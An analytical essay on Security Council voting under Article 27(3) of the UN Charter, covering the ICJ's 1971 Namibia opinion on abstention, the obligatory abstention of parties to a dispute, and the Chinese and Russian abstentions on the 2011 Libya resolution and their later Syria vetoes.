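The presumption alone could not have answered South Africa's objection. It applies to a resolution that the body has passed in accordance with its rules, and South Africa argued that the Council had not done that. The Council's written rules did not settle this, since on voting they only refer back to the Charter, and so to the disputed words in Article 27. Because the objection concerned its own competence, the Court examined it rather than relying on the presumption.

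### Paragraph 22: the Court's reasoning

After a short statement of South Africa's argument in paragraph 21, the Court answered it in paragraph 22. Its answer has four steps.

The Court began with the Council's record. It found that over a long period the rulings of presidents and the positions of members, "in particular its permanent members", had "consistently and uniformly" treated voluntary abstention as no bar to adopting resolutions. It cited no particular ruling or vote, but El-Khouri's ruling, the French and Cuban rulings and the long list of resolutions largely support the finding. "Uniformly" is too strong for the early years, given what the Soviet Union said in 1946 and what elected members such as Argentina said in 1949, but it is hard to fault for the period from 1950 until the protests of 1966. The finding covers only voluntary abstention. The Court did not say whether the Council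 may act while a permanent member is absent, as the Council had done over Korea.

The Court then said that a member that abstains "does not signify its objection to the approval of what is being proposed", and that if it wants to stop the resolution, it "has only to cast a negative vote". This is the closest the Court came to explaining how an abstaining member can be said to concur.

The Court's wording largely avoids South Africa's point that Britain and the Soviet Union had criticised the resolutions on which they abstained, because it separates what a member thinks of a proposal from whether it objects to the Council's approving it. Britain disliked the question in resolution 284 but let the Council ask it by abstaining. Gromyko had drawn the same distinction over Spain. On this view, Article 27 protects each permanent member from a decision it is determined to stop, and a member has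 had that protection if it could have voted no, even if it chose not to.

This explains the purpose of the veto well, but it does not fully account for the Charter's wording, which requires concurring *votes*. The Court relied on how members had since applied those words. It did not discuss the French text, the private understanding of 1945 or what officials had told the American Senate.

The Court next addressed the Council's enlargement, noting that the procedure "has continued unchanged" since the amendment of Article 27 in 1965. It gave no other answer to the argument that states would have had to accept the practice again for the larger Council. The Court evidently thought that continuing the practice was sufficient acceptance.

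There was some evidence for that. Stavropoulos listed three resolutions from 1966 alone on which permanent members had abstained, including the Beira resolution. Sievers and Daws note that in 1969 the Council adopted a resolution on Guinea with China, France, Britain and the United States abstaining. But five years is a short time, and two governments had protested during it. The Court should have explained why their protests did not matter.

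The explanation may lie in the last step, where the Court said that the procedure "has been generally accepted by Members of the United Nations" and that it showed "a general practice of that Organization". Here the Court moved from the Council to the whole membership, as Stavropoulos had in his article. It needed to, because the permanent members could not take a protection away from everyone else through their own practice. The word "generally" also matters, because two objectors could have defeated the practice if the Court had required every member to accept it. General acceptance was possible despite them, particularly since both had objected late.

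The Court left open how acceptance by the members produces this legal result. It wrote that the Council's members had "interpreted" the practice, which suggests that the Charter allowed it all along. But it relied on general acceptance, which could also support the view that the practice had changed the Charter. The Court did not discuss the difference between interpreting the Charter and changing it, nor did it discuss the Charter's amendment procedure or the Vienna conference's vote on changing treaties by practice.

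### The other judges

Several judges disagreed with parts of the opinion. Onyeama agreed that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal, but he differed from the Court's approach on the participation of one of the judges, South Africa's request to appoint its own judge for the case, the Court's competence to examine the validity of UN resolutions, and the effect of resolution 276. He did not raise abstention as a point of disagreement, although the question of validity would have been a natural place to do so.

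Gros (1971), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Gros*, disagreed with the Court on both substance and preliminary points. He too objected to the composition of the bench. He thought the Court was wrong to treat Namibia as a "situation" when there was plainly a dispute between South Africa and other states, and that South Africa should therefore have had its own judge. The Court had used the same distinction between a situation and a dispute to dismiss South Africa's separate claim that parties to the dispute should have abstained. If Gros was right, the Court had a weaker answer to that claim, but this would not cast doubt on what it said about members that abstain by choice.

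### Why a non-binding opinion became the accepted answer

An advisory opinion advises the UN body that asked for it. It does not bind states as a judgment binds the two sides in a lawsuit, so South Africa was free to go on disagreeing. Yet Sievers and Daws write that the Court's reading of "concurring votes" has won acceptance as definitive.

It helped that the opinion let the Council keep counting votes as it had for 25 years. The opposite answer would have cast doubt on the Council's recent decisions, and probably its future ones too, because permanent members would have had to vote for measures they had been willing only to tolerate. Some might have done so, and others would have vetoed them.

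The Secretary-General had told Portugal that the Council was the body with authority to interpret Article 27 on this question. South Africa had then put its case to the International Court of Justice. After June 1971 the Council and the Court agreed, so a state that still held the strict view had no obvious place to argue for it. It could refuse to carry out a resolution, but other states could cite both the presumption in paragraph 20 and the conclusion in paragraph 22.

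The permanent members are best placed to reopen the question but have the least reason to do so. To revive the strict reading, a permanent member would have to claim that its own abstention had blocked a resolution, and everyone would ask why it had not voted no. It would also give up an option that all five had found useful by 1948, and its own measures could fail whenever another permanent member was willing to let them pass but not to vote for them.

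The opinion's authority therefore comes as much from the Council's practice as from the reasoning in paragraph 22, which is thin. Its three sentences left most of the contrary arguments unanswered and would probably not have settled the matter if the five permanent members had been divided in 1971. They were not, and lawyers have cited the paragraph ever since because in it the Court confirmed what the Council was already doing.

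Later votes went further than those the Court had considered. The 1973 resolution on a Middle East peace conference passed with ten votes, none from a permanent member. Four permanent members abstained and China did not take part. In January 2020, France was the only permanent member to vote for a resolution on aid to Syria, while China, Russia, Britain and the United States abstained. Some observers wondered whether the resolution would have failed if France had also abstained. Sievers and Daws replied that it would still have passed, citing the Council's past practice and the 1971 opinion.

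## Where the legal views part: amendment by practice, five abstentions, and parties to a dispute

The Council and the Court have agreed since 1971 that a resolution can pass when a permanent member chooses to abstain. Lawyers still disagree about whether this practice interpreted the Charter or amended it. The Court did not discuss a vote in which none of the five permanent members is in favour, or one that a permanent member fails to attend. It said little about when the Charter obliges a member to abstain.

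### Did practice interpret the Charter or change it?

Under Article 31(3)(b) of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later practice in applying it if that practice "establishes the agreement of the parties regarding its interpretation". This means the agreement of all the parties. An interpreter may use practice by only some of them as a supplementary aid, but need not.

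The Convention has no rule on changing a treaty through practice. In 1966 the International Law Commission had proposed one, draft article 38, which said a treaty "may be modified by subsequent practice" if the practice established the parties' agreement to modify it. South Africa relied heavily on the Vienna conference's decision to delete this article. The United Nations' *38th meeting of the Committee of the Whole* (1968) shows that delegates had different reasons for wanting it deleted. The American delegate worried that vice-consuls and third secretaries might misread a treaty and change it without their governments' knowledge. The delegates of Turkey, Colombia and the Philippines thought the article conflicted with their constitutions. Uruguay's delegate asked whether it would apply to the UN Charter. Poland's delegate accepted that unanimous practice could modify a treaty but thought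 the subject too complicated for a single article, and Israel's delegate thought interpretation and modification had much the same consequences.

Humphrey Waldock, the conference's expert consultant, defended the draft. He said the Commission had asked whether a practice "departed so far from any reasonable interpretation of the terms" that it amounted to a modification. He also said the article rested on good faith, because a state that had let others act on a shared understanding of the law could not then call their acts illegal.

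Britain, China, the Soviet Union and the United States voted to delete the article, as did Portugal and South Africa, while France abstained. The first four had been abstaining in the Council for twenty years, and the article would have given that practice a simple legal basis. They may have thought they were only interpreting the Charter and did not need the article, or they may not have had the Council in mind.

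The deletion proved less than South Africa claimed. In its conclusions on subsequent practice, the International Law Commission (2018) reported that many writers think the conference left the question open, and that practice can therefore still modify a treaty under customary law. The Commission did not adopt that view. It concluded that states are presumed to be interpreting a treaty when they apply it, and that modification by practice "has not been generally recognized".

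International courts have not settled whether practice can amend a treaty either. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights found strong signs that European states had amended their human rights convention to prohibit the death penalty, partly by observing a moratorium on executions. But the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body has refused any interpretation that would modify a treaty obligation. The International Law Commission inferred that the answer depends first on the treaty concerned. That makes it harder to argue that practice modified the UN Charter, which has its own amendment procedure. The Commission also thought the objection to informally bypassing such procedures had grown stronger since the 1960s.

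The Commission's commentary says that the Court, in the Namibia opinion, gave practice an important effect on the Charter's meaning but stopped short of recognising an amendment, though it notes that others have read the opinion as implying one. It adds that the Court has sometimes reached interpretations that fit the parties' practice but are hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of the words. Paragraph 22 of the opinion seems to be an example. By Waldock's test, the Council's practice is close to the line between interpretation and amendment. The English text of Article 27(3) can just about be read to allow it, but the French, which requires the votes of all the permanent members, hardly can.

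According to the Commission, an international organisation's practice may express an agreement among its member states, and it may also help in its own right to interpret the treaty that set up the organisation. The Commission read the Namibia opinion as combining the Council's practice with the members' general acceptance of it. This reading answers Gross's objection that the Council cannot bind other states by repeating its own conduct, but only if those states accepted the practice. Silence counts as acceptance only when the circumstances call for a reaction, and the Commission warned that this is not easily shown. The circumstances probably did call for a reaction in the Council's case, because the Assembly repeatedly had to vote on admissions that depended on the practice.

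The commentary also suggests an answer to the protests of 1966, which the Court never explained. Drawing on one of the Court's later judgments, the Commission wrote that when a state clearly disavows a shared understanding, later practice loses much of its significance but earlier practice keeps its significance. On this view, the protests by Portugal and South Africa weakened the evidence from the years after 1966 but not from the previous two decades. The two states could still reply that the earlier understanding had applied only to a Council of eleven members.

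The choice between the two theories matters most if a permanent member wants to return to the strict reading. If the practice is an agreed interpretation, the members could replace it with another, but good faith would prevent a single state from disavowing it. No permanent member has shown any sign of wanting to return to the strict reading, and the rule is settled even though its legal basis is not. The United Nations' *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2026) records another example of the practice, resolution 2826, which the Council adopted by 13-0-2 with China and Russia abstaining.

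### A resolution with no permanent member in favour

On four occasions the Council has adopted a resolution on which four permanent members abstained, according to Sievers and Daws.

| Resolution | Subject | Permanent members abstaining | The fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202 (May 1965) | Southern Rhodesia | France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States | China, in favour |
| 275 (1969) | Guinea | China, France, United Kingdom, United States | Soviet Union, in favour |
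| 344 (December 1973) | Middle East peace conference | France, Soviet Union, United Kingdom, United States | China, not participating |
| 2504 (January 2020) | Aid to Syria | China, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | France, in favour |

Resolution 2504 was a compromise that kept two border crossings open for aid, and the four members that abstained had different reasons for doing so. Some observers wondered whether it would have failed if France had abstained too. Their question had some basis in the text of Article 27(3), because the nine votes cannot include those of the permanent members if all of them abstain.

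But the article's wording does not support a minimum of one affirmative vote from the permanent members. It refers to "the permanent members", not to one of them, so if it requires affirmative votes from permanent members, it requires them from all five. The Council stopped applying it that way in 1946. If a permanent member can concur by abstaining, all five can do so.

South Africa argued that small states should not have to obey the Council without the great powers' backing. This argument is harder to answer when all five permanent members abstain, because none of them backs the decision. The Court did not have to deal with such a case, since by June 1971 the Council had never adopted anything without at least one permanent member voting for it. The Court's reasoning covers five abstentions as well as two, though the Court never said so.

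Resolution 344 of 15 December 1973 was the first adopted without a vote in favour from any permanent member, but it is a limited precedent. China did not participate in the vote, so strictly speaking the Council has still not adopted a resolution with five abstentions, though nothing in its practice suggests that this would make a difference. The resolution also concerned a peace conference and imposed no sanctions, so no state had much reason to challenge it. A government facing sanctions that no permanent member had voted for would have a reason to challenge them. It would probably lose, given the 1971 opinion and resolution 344, but nobody has tested the point on a Chapter VII measure.

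Such a vote is also hard to win. If all five permanent members abstain, a draft needs the votes of nine of the ten elected members. Sievers and Daws list three drafts that failed for lack of votes when four permanent members abstained: on Bosnia in 1993, southern Lebanon in 1996 and the Middle East in 2000.

### Absence and the Korean War

In January 1950 the Soviet delegate, Yakov Malik, walked out of the Council because it would not expel the representative of the Republic of China, whose government had lost the mainland to the Communists and moved to Taiwan. The Soviet Union announced that it would not attend, or recognise the Council's decisions, until that representative had gone, but the Council continued its work without it.

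North Korea invaded the South on 25 June. That day the Council adopted resolution 82, which found a breach of the peace and called on North Korea to withdraw, with nine votes in favour and Yugoslavia abstaining. On 27 June it adopted resolution 83, which recommended that UN members help South Korea repel the attack. Seven members voted for it, Yugoslavia voted against, and Egypt and India did not take part. On 7 July the Council adopted resolution 84 by seven votes to none, with three abstentions. It recommended that states sending troops put them under an American command. Malik came back on 1 August, when it was the Soviet Union's turn to preside, and could veto further measures from then on.

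The Soviet Union said that the resolution of 27 June had no legal force, for two reasons. It had not concurred, and one of the seven votes came from a delegate who, in its view, did not represent China. The second objection did not depend on the Soviet absence, because the Council then needed seven votes and the resolution would have had only six without China's.

The Council's best argument on absence is that Article 28 requires its members to be represented at all times. If an absent permanent member could block decisions, it could shut the Council down by breaking that duty. The Soviet Union had also accepted by 1949 that a permanent member's abstention did not block a resolution, so it could no longer argue that all five had to vote in favour and instead had to show that absence was different from abstention.

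A member that abstains has heard the debate and let the draft through, whereas the Soviet Union had walked out in protest and declared in advance that it would not recognise the results. The Court's statement that an abstaining member "does not signify its objection" therefore does not fit a boycott. Its other point, that a permanent member need only vote no to block a resolution, fits better, because the Soviet Union had two days between the first and second votes to send Malik back.

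Other states largely sided with the Council, as Liang's list of 51 governments shows. In November 1950 the General Assembly adopted the "Uniting for Peace" resolution, which lets it recommend collective measures when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Council from acting. In February 1951 it called on states to assist the UN action in Korea. Security Council Report cites a handbook by Erica Gaston and Adam Day, who note disagreement about whether the Assembly was ratifying the Council's decisions or proposing something further. If it was ratifying them, most UN members had accepted that the Council could act in the Soviet Union's absence. If not, the later stages of the war had their own legal basis, and the Assembly's vote is weaker evidence that members accepted this.

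The accepted view today is that a permanent member's absence does not count as a veto. This view rests on weaker evidence than the rule on abstention, because there are far fewer cases, the permanent member most concerned protested, and the Court's 1971 opinion refers only to voluntary abstention. The weakness has mattered little in practice, since a permanent member that wants to block a measure can attend and vote no.

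### When a party to a dispute must abstain

The obligation to abstain came out of an argument among the great powers in 1944. The Soviet Union wanted permanent members to keep the veto even in their own disputes, while Britain thought no member should vote on a matter to which it was a party. The United States proposed that parties abstain when the Council was trying to settle a dispute peacefully, but vote as usual when it was deciding on enforcement. Roosevelt sent this formula to Churchill and Stalin on 5 December 1944, as Pezzano recounts in *La abstención obligatoria en el Consejo de Seguridad*, a Spanish-language study of the rule. Stalin accepted it at Yalta in return for separate UN seats for some of the Soviet republics.

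The American formula became the proviso at the end of Article 27(3). Security Council Report's *In Hindsight*, a short review of the rule, sets out four conditions, all of which must hold before a member has to abstain:

- the decision is not procedural;
- it falls under Chapter VI, or under Article 52(3) on regional settlement;
- there is a dispute;
- the member is a party to it.

The rule applies equally to elected members, but it matters much less for them because they have no veto.

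South Africa relied on the proviso in 1970. It argued that it was in a dispute with other UN members over Namibia, so any of them on the Council should have abstained. It also said that Article 32 required the Council to invite it to the discussion, because it was a party to the dispute and had no seat on the Council.

The International Court of Justice answered both points in paragraphs 23 to 26. It agreed that Article 32 was mandatory, but only once the Council had determined that the matter was a dispute. The Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a "situation", and no member state had suggested treating it as anything else. The Court said South Africa should have raised any objection in the Council at the time, not for the first time before the Court. It gave a "similar answer" on the proviso, which also requires the Council to determine beforehand that a dispute exists and which members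 are parties to it.

This makes the proviso very easy to avoid. Someone has to raise the issue before the vote, and the Council then has to make a finding that its members usually prefer not to make. The Court did not say how many votes the finding needs, or whether the member accused of being a party could veto it. Akira Kato, a scholar quoted by Security Council Report, argues that calling something a "situation" does not remove the duty to abstain, because a situation and a dispute can exist side by side. This reading of the proviso seems right, since the text mentions only disputes and does not require anyone to label them as such, but it is hard to reconcile with paragraph 26.

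From the start, Council members avoided deciding whether parties to a dispute had to abstain. In February 1946 the Netherlands asked whether the parties should vote on two drafts about British troops in Greece. The sponsors withdrew the drafts, and the president summed up the discussion instead. Later that month France and Britain objected when the president ruled that they had a dispute with Syria and Lebanon, but they said they would abstain anyway.

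A few members did follow the rule that parties to a dispute must abstain. The UN's record of Council practice shows eight cases between 1946 and 1951, four by India, three by Britain and one by Egypt. The clearest examples concern Kashmir. India abstained as a party throughout its term on the Council in 1950 and 1951, and Pakistan did the same in a vote in December 1952. One of India's abstentions was on the appointment of Sir Owen Dixon as the Council's representative for the two countries in April 1950, while the Soviet Union was boycotting the Council. Before abstaining on a Palestine resolution in November 1950, Egypt said it had consulted the scholars and the precedents, "or rather the lack of precedents", Pezzano reports.

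The practice then collapsed. The scholar Enrico Milano counted sixteen failures to observe the rule between 1952 and 1990. Argentina, in the 1960 dispute over Eichmann, was the last member to cite the proviso as its reason for not voting. Britain did not take part in a 1980 vote on Southern Rhodesia, which it was administering before independence, but it did not mention Article 27(3).

The most striking lapse came on 15 March 2014, when Russia vetoed a draft that would have declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid. The draft urged the parties to seek a "peaceful resolution of this dispute through direct political dialogue", which is the language of Chapter VI. Sievers and Daws (2017) point out in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* that no Council member said Russia had to abstain. Security Council Report suggests that some elected members may not have known the rule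 well or may have been reluctant to challenge Russia alone, and that the other permanent members may have been thinking of their own future votes.

After that veto, Security Council Report concluded that obligatory abstentions "seem to have vanished under a tacit agreement". Perhaps practice could end the proviso, as it settled what "concurring votes" means, but the practice differs in the two cases. Council presidents announced the rule on voluntary abstention, members relied on it openly, and the Assembly acted on the results. Members mostly just ignored the proviso, and nobody announced that it had lapsed. The International Law Commission says that a "manifest misapplication" of a treaty does not count as applying it, so a party to a dispute that votes when the Charter plainly forbids it does not help to reinterpret the Charter.

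States have also begun to object. When Russia vetoed a draft on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Norway said that Russia should have abstained "in the spirit of the Charter". In the 2024 Pact for the Future, an agreement on reforming international cooperation, UN members called for full adherence to Article 27(3). Nine speakers from outside the Council, some representing groups of states, asked for the same at its debate on working methods in November 2025, but no Council member did. The evidence favours Kato's conclusion that the duty to abstain is still in force, although permanent members currently face few consequences for ignoring it.

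### Reviving the rule, and why sanctions would remain open to a veto

In its March 2026 study of the veto, Security Council Report examined several ways to revive the proviso. The Council could adopt a resolution or a formal statement that defined "dispute" and "party". That would carry the most authority but need the cooperation of the permanent members, who have the most to lose. The General Assembly could adopt its own definition without them, but that definition would have political weight without the same legal standing. A vague compromise text might also give members new excuses for ignoring the rule.

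The Assembly or the Council could also ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, though the Council has requested only one, the Namibia opinion. The Court might clear up the uncertainty left by paragraph 26, but it might also confirm that the Council must first find that a dispute exists, which would leave the states that had asked for the opinion worse off.

Two smaller steps would not need the permanent members' permission. UN members could sign a joint commitment to abstain whenever they were parties to a dispute. Drafters could also cite Chapter VI explicitly in resolutions, so that a party could not later claim that the text fell under another part of the Charter. Pezzano found only one resolution among nearly two thousand that did this, a 2003 text on Western Sahara. Both steps are worth taking, although a permanent member could decline to sign and still vote against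 the draft.

Even if every member observed the proviso, a permanent member could still veto sanctions on a partner state. The permanent member might not count as a "party" to the dispute. Council members have debated whether the word covers a state that gives another substantial diplomatic, political and military support, but they have never agreed that it does. A wider definition would help only with Chapter VI. The permanent member would have to abstain when the Council voted to investigate the dispute or recommend terms of settlement, and the Council could then build up a record against the partner state. But the permanent member could still vote on a Chapter VII measure, and its vote against would defeat the draft.

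The great powers accepted the proviso in 1945 on those terms. Extending it to sanctions or authorised force would require an amendment to the Charter, which all five permanent members would have to ratify. Without one, the Council can impose sanctions on a permanent member's partner only if that member chooses not to veto them.

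## Libya in 2011: the abstentions by China and Russia and what followed

On 17 March 2011 China and Russia abstained when the Security Council voted to authorise air strikes in Libya, though either could have vetoed the resolution. According to Allison's *Unheilige Allianz* (2013), the Council had never before given so broad a mandate to use force for humanitarian purposes against the will of a functioning state. By the end of October, rebels with NATO air support had overthrown the government. China and Russia said that the campaign had gone beyond what the Council had allowed, and Russia cited Libya when it vetoed a draft resolution on Syria that autumn.

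### From sanctions to authorised force

Protests against Muammar Qadhafi, who had ruled Libya since 1969, broke out in Benghazi in mid-February, and his forces used live ammunition and heavy weapons against the protesters. Libya's delegation in New York turned against him. On 25 February it asked the Council for a "swift, decisive and courageous resolution", and the next day it wrote in support of referring the violence to the International Criminal Court.

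At the UN Security Council's *6491st meeting* (2011), all fifteen members voted for resolution 1970. Under Chapter VII, the resolution imposed an arms embargo on Libya, banned its leaders from travelling and froze their assets. It also referred the situation to the International Criminal Court, which China, Russia and the United States had not joined. China said it had voted in favour because of the special situation in Libya and the views of Arab and African countries. Vitaly Churkin, Russia's representative, said that the resolution did not allow forceful interference, which he said could make things worse. Russia had therefore put its objection to military action on record almost three weeks before its abstention allowed the Council to authorise such action.

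The sanctions did not stop Qadhafi, whose troops retook towns from the rebels and advanced on Benghazi. On 12 March the Arab League asked the Council for a no-fly zone and safe areas in places exposed to shelling. France, Britain and the United States worked on a draft resolution that went further, and Alain Juppé, the French foreign minister, came to New York to present it. He told the Council it had very little time left, "perhaps only a matter of hours".

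The Council adopted resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining (United Nations, *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya*, 2011). Paragraph 4 authorised states to take "all necessary measures", the Council's usual phrase for armed force, to protect civilians and "civilian populated areas under threat of attack". Paragraph 8 allowed the same measures to enforce a ban on flights over Libya. Other paragraphs tightened the arms embargo and froze the assets of the central bank and the national oil company.

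The resolution expressly excluded only one kind of force, a "foreign occupation force of any form" on Libyan territory. It demanded a ceasefire but did not say what the states using force should do if the rebels also kept fighting. It neither authorised the removal of the government nor forbade it. States had to notify the Secretary-General and report what they did, but they did not need the Council's approval for particular targets. The authorisation had no end date, so it would continue until the Council adopted a resolution ending it, which France, Britain or the United States could veto.

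### What China and Russia said about their votes

Li Baodong of China, who was presiding over the Council that month, explained his country's abstention after the vote. He said China always opposed the use of force while peaceful means remained, and that it had "serious difficulty" with the text because its specific questions about the draft had gone unanswered. He said China had allowed the resolution to pass out of regard for the requests of the Arab League and the African Union.

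Churkin also complained of unanswered questions about how the measures would be enforced, by which states and within what limits. He said that Russia had not prevented the adoption of the resolution but still thought an immediate ceasefire was the best way to save lives. According to *Russia on the military intervention in Libya* (2011), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW, he also said the resolution departed from the Arab League's proposal and opened the way to wide-ranging military intervention.

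Both governments therefore knew that the mandate was loose when they allowed it to pass. They also had good reason to know that its supporters wanted Qadhafi gone. On 26 February the American representative had told the Council that President Obama thought Qadhafi should leave immediately. On 17 March even Germany's representative, explaining Germany's abstention, said the Council intended to tell Qadhafi and his associates that their time was over.

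### Why neither used its veto

The Arab League's request is the best-supported explanation for the abstentions, because it appears in both countries' statements and in most analyses of the vote. Yun Sun, writing for the Stimson Center two weeks later, argued that China tries to avoid being isolated on the Council and considers the positions of regional organisations when judging whether it is isolated. China and Russia had both vetoed drafts on Burma in 2007 and on sanctions against Zimbabwe in 2008, and neither draft had the full support of the regional organisation. In 2011, no important regional organisation took Libya's side.

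China seems to have looked for a way to defeat the draft without a veto. Paal (2011), in *China*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Chinese diplomats tried hard to persuade members of the Arab League or the African Union to oppose the two Libya resolutions. Four of the ten votes for resolution 1973 came from members of these groups: Gabon, Lebanon, Nigeria and South Africa. If any two had abstained, the draft would have failed with eight votes, without a Chinese veto. Paal says China went along only after it failed to find this diplomatic cover.

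China's reliance on the African Union's position is less convincing than its reliance on the Arab League's. The preamble of resolution 1973 records that the League wanted a no-fly zone, but it says only that the African Union had condemned the violence and set up a committee on Libya. In June that committee complained to the Council that others had marginalised the African Union. But all three African members of the Council had voted for the resolution, which made it harder for China to argue that Africa opposed it.

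China also had about 36,000 workers in Libya and $18 billion in projects, mostly in railways and oil, according to Paal. It sent a frigate and four military transport aircraft to help evacuate its people. But nearly all of them had left by the first week of March, according to analysts quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Analysts Puzzle Over Libya Vote*, so China did not need to abstain to get them home. The projects could have been a reason to vote either way, since a veto might have protected contracts with Qadhafi's government and an abstention might have helped China keep them if the rebels won.

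Courtney Fung, a political scientist, told the University of Hong Kong that she did not find a strict economic explanation of China's votes very persuasive. According to Singapore Management University's account of her work, she argues that China cares about its standing with two groups, the other great powers and the developing countries with their regional organisations. On Libya, three Western great powers and the regional organisations all wanted a strong response. Her explanation fits what China said at the time, but a concern for standing is hard to distinguish from ordinary reluctance to anger so many governments at once.

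Russia had fewer economic reasons to get involved. OSW describes North Africa as secondary in Russian foreign policy, with interests limited to energy and arms sales. It gives three reasons for the abstention: the Arab states had asked for a no-fly zone, Russia wanted good relations with France, and the abstentions by Brazil, China and India made it easier to stay neutral. China and Russia probably made it easier for each other to abstain, since a country that cast the only veto would have taken the blame alone.

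Weak interests in Libya would not alone have led Russia to abstain. Russia in Global Affairs, a Moscow journal, notes that Russia had no interests in Zimbabwe in 2008 either, but vetoed sanctions on it as a matter of principle. Libya differed mainly in the scale of the violence and in the opposition it faced from almost the whole region.

The decision also depended on who was president of Russia. Dmitry Medvedev was president, and his predecessor, Vladimir Putin, was prime minister. On 21 March Putin told workers at a missile factory that the resolution was "defective and flawed" and resembled medieval calls for crusades (The Moscow Times, 2011). Hours later Medvedev called such language unacceptable. He told reporters that the resolution "on the whole reflects our understanding of the situation in Libya" (Interfax, *Expressions like "crusades" unacceptable with respect to situation in Libya*,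 2011). He also said that he had personally given the instruction to abstain. OSW suggests that he may have decided in haste after consulting few people.

The Soviet Union had abstained in 1966 when the Council authorised Britain to use force off Beira, so a Carnegie Endowment (2011) commentary exaggerated in treating Russia's abstention on resolution 1973 as unprecedented in Russian foreign policy. But Russia might well have vetoed the resolution if Putin had been president. The abstention is a poor guide to what Russia would usually do, because it depended on President Medvedev's judgement and Putin openly opposed it.

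### The campaign and the dispute over the mandate

France, Britain and the United States began air strikes on 19 March, and NATO took command at the end of the month. On the second day, the Russian foreign ministry objected that the use of force went beyond the resolution. On 28 March Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said the coalition was striking columns of Qadhafi's troops and supporting armed insurgents. He called this intervention in a civil war (The Moscow Times, *Lavrov Says No UN Mandate for Strikes on Libya*, 2011) and said the Council had authorised force only to protect civilians. Chinese officials said they had not understood "all necessary measures" to include attacks on ground forces, and President Hu Jintao criticised Nicolas Sarkozy, the French president, in person.

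Over the following months, according to Allison, Russia also accused the coalition of treating Qadhafi and his relatives as legitimate targets, using disproportionate force that killed civilians, and attacking civilian facilities. South Africa had voted for the resolution, but it also objected, telling the Council in July that the purpose had been to protect civilians, not to change the regime.

The states that carried out the campaign replied that removing Qadhafi by force was not their mandate, but that civilians would not be safe while he held power. Obama, Sarkozy and David Cameron, the British prime minister, made this argument in a joint newspaper article in April and concluded that NATO had to continue its operations. They could also point to Qadhafi's conduct. According to the United Nations' *Repertoire of the Practice of the Security Council, 2010-2011*, the Secretary-General told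 the Council on 24 March that there was no evidence of the ceasefire the Libyan authorities claimed. When a representative of the new Libyan authorities took the country's seat in September, he said the two resolutions had saved thousands of lives.

The wording of paragraph 4 supports the coalition's case for the early strikes. It covers populated areas under *threat* of attack, so states could hit an armoured column on the road to Benghazi before it started shelling the city. China's claim to have understood "all necessary measures" more narrowly is hard to accept, because as a permanent member it had seen the Council use the phrase before. Putin contradicted Lavrov by complaining that the resolution "allows everything". If he was right, the coalition could hardly have exceeded it.

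The coalition's reply is weaker for the later months, when the rebels were attacking towns held by government forces. The danger to civilians in those towns came partly from the rebels' advance, which NATO was helping. By then protecting civilians had become almost the same operation as winning the war, although the resolution had authorised only the protection of civilians. The resolution also demanded a ceasefire, which is hard to reconcile with air support for one side's offensive.

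Russia's position shifted during the campaign. Medvedev hinted in late April that Qadhafi should step down, and after the G8 summit in May he said that all eight leaders agreed on this. Allison doubts that the aim of removing Qadhafi surprised Medvedev or clear-sighted Russian diplomats. In his account, the Russian government was particularly angry that it could not use the resolution to limit the operation. It tried unsuccessfully to have the Council examine whether NATO was complying with the mandate.

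China and Russia lost most of their control over the mandate when they abstained. Before the vote, either could have threatened a veto unless the sponsors added a time limit, a list of permitted targets or a ban on helping the rebels. Afterwards, they needed nine votes and no veto from the three Western permanent members to change anything. On 16 September Russia and South Africa expressed disappointment that the no-fly zone would continue although the threat that had justified it was over. Qadhafi died on 20 October, after an air strike on his convoy as he tried to escape. A week later the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2016, which ended the authorisation.

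### Whether Libya led to the vetoes on Syria

Protests in Syria began in the spring of 2011, and Bashar al-Assad's government suppressed them violently. On 4 October China and Russia vetoed a draft that condemned the repression and threatened sanctions. Medvedev, who had ordered the Libya abstention, defended the veto. According to The Moscow Times' *Medvedev Defends Veto of UN Resolution on Syria* (2011), he said the sponsors had refused to add a clause ruling out foreign military interference, which meant they were "not excluding a repetition of the Libyan scenario".

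In February 2012 China and Russia vetoed a second draft on Syria, which did not mention coercive measures. The other thirteen Council members voted for it, including Germany and India, which had abstained on Libya. By March 2026, Security Council Report had counted eighteen vetoed drafts on Syria. Russia vetoed all of them, ten jointly with China.

Several writers at the time accepted Russia's explanation, at least in part. Trenin (2012), in *Russia's Line in the Sand on Syria*, attributed the Russian position mainly to Libya, along with doubts about the Syrian opposition and suspicion of American motives. Queen Mary University of London's *Syria* describes a sense of betrayal and humiliation over Libya, and Putin's determination to prevent further Western-led regime change. The timing also fits, since by May 2011, while NATO was bombing Libya, Lavrov was already warning that it would be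 very dangerous to repeat the Libyan experience in Syria, Yemen or Bahrain.

The public statements are weaker evidence than they look, because Russia may have wanted a veto anyway and Libya gave it a respectable reason. Many governments disliked how the campaign had ended, and far fewer would have sympathised with a wish to protect Assad. Russia and China had also vetoed draft resolutions on the repressive governments of Burma and Zimbabwe before 2011. Libya was an exception to that pattern, so their return to vetoes on Syria does not need a special explanation.

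Russia also had closer ties to Assad. It kept supplying his government with weapons and had a small naval base at Tartus. Trenin noted that commentators often called Syria Russia's last ally in the Middle East, although a foreign ministry spokesman denied that Russia had become an "advocate" for Assad's government (The Moscow Times, 2011). These ties may not be enough to explain the vetoes, because Russia's material interests in Syria were small, according to both the Queen Mary analysis and Allison.

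*Russia and Syria* (Allison 2013), the English original of the German article, argues that resistance to another Libya "in itself does not explain Russian policy". It gives more weight to fears about order inside Russia. One was that Islamist networks might carry the conflict to the North Caucasus. Another was that if the West could declare Assad illegitimate, it could later do the same to the Russian government or its authoritarian neighbours. The German version also mentions the protest movement in Russia, but those demonstrations began in December 2011, after the first veto, and so cannot explain it. Allison's explanation is still partly connected to Libya, since Qadhafi's fall was a recent example of the foreign-backed regime change that Russia feared.

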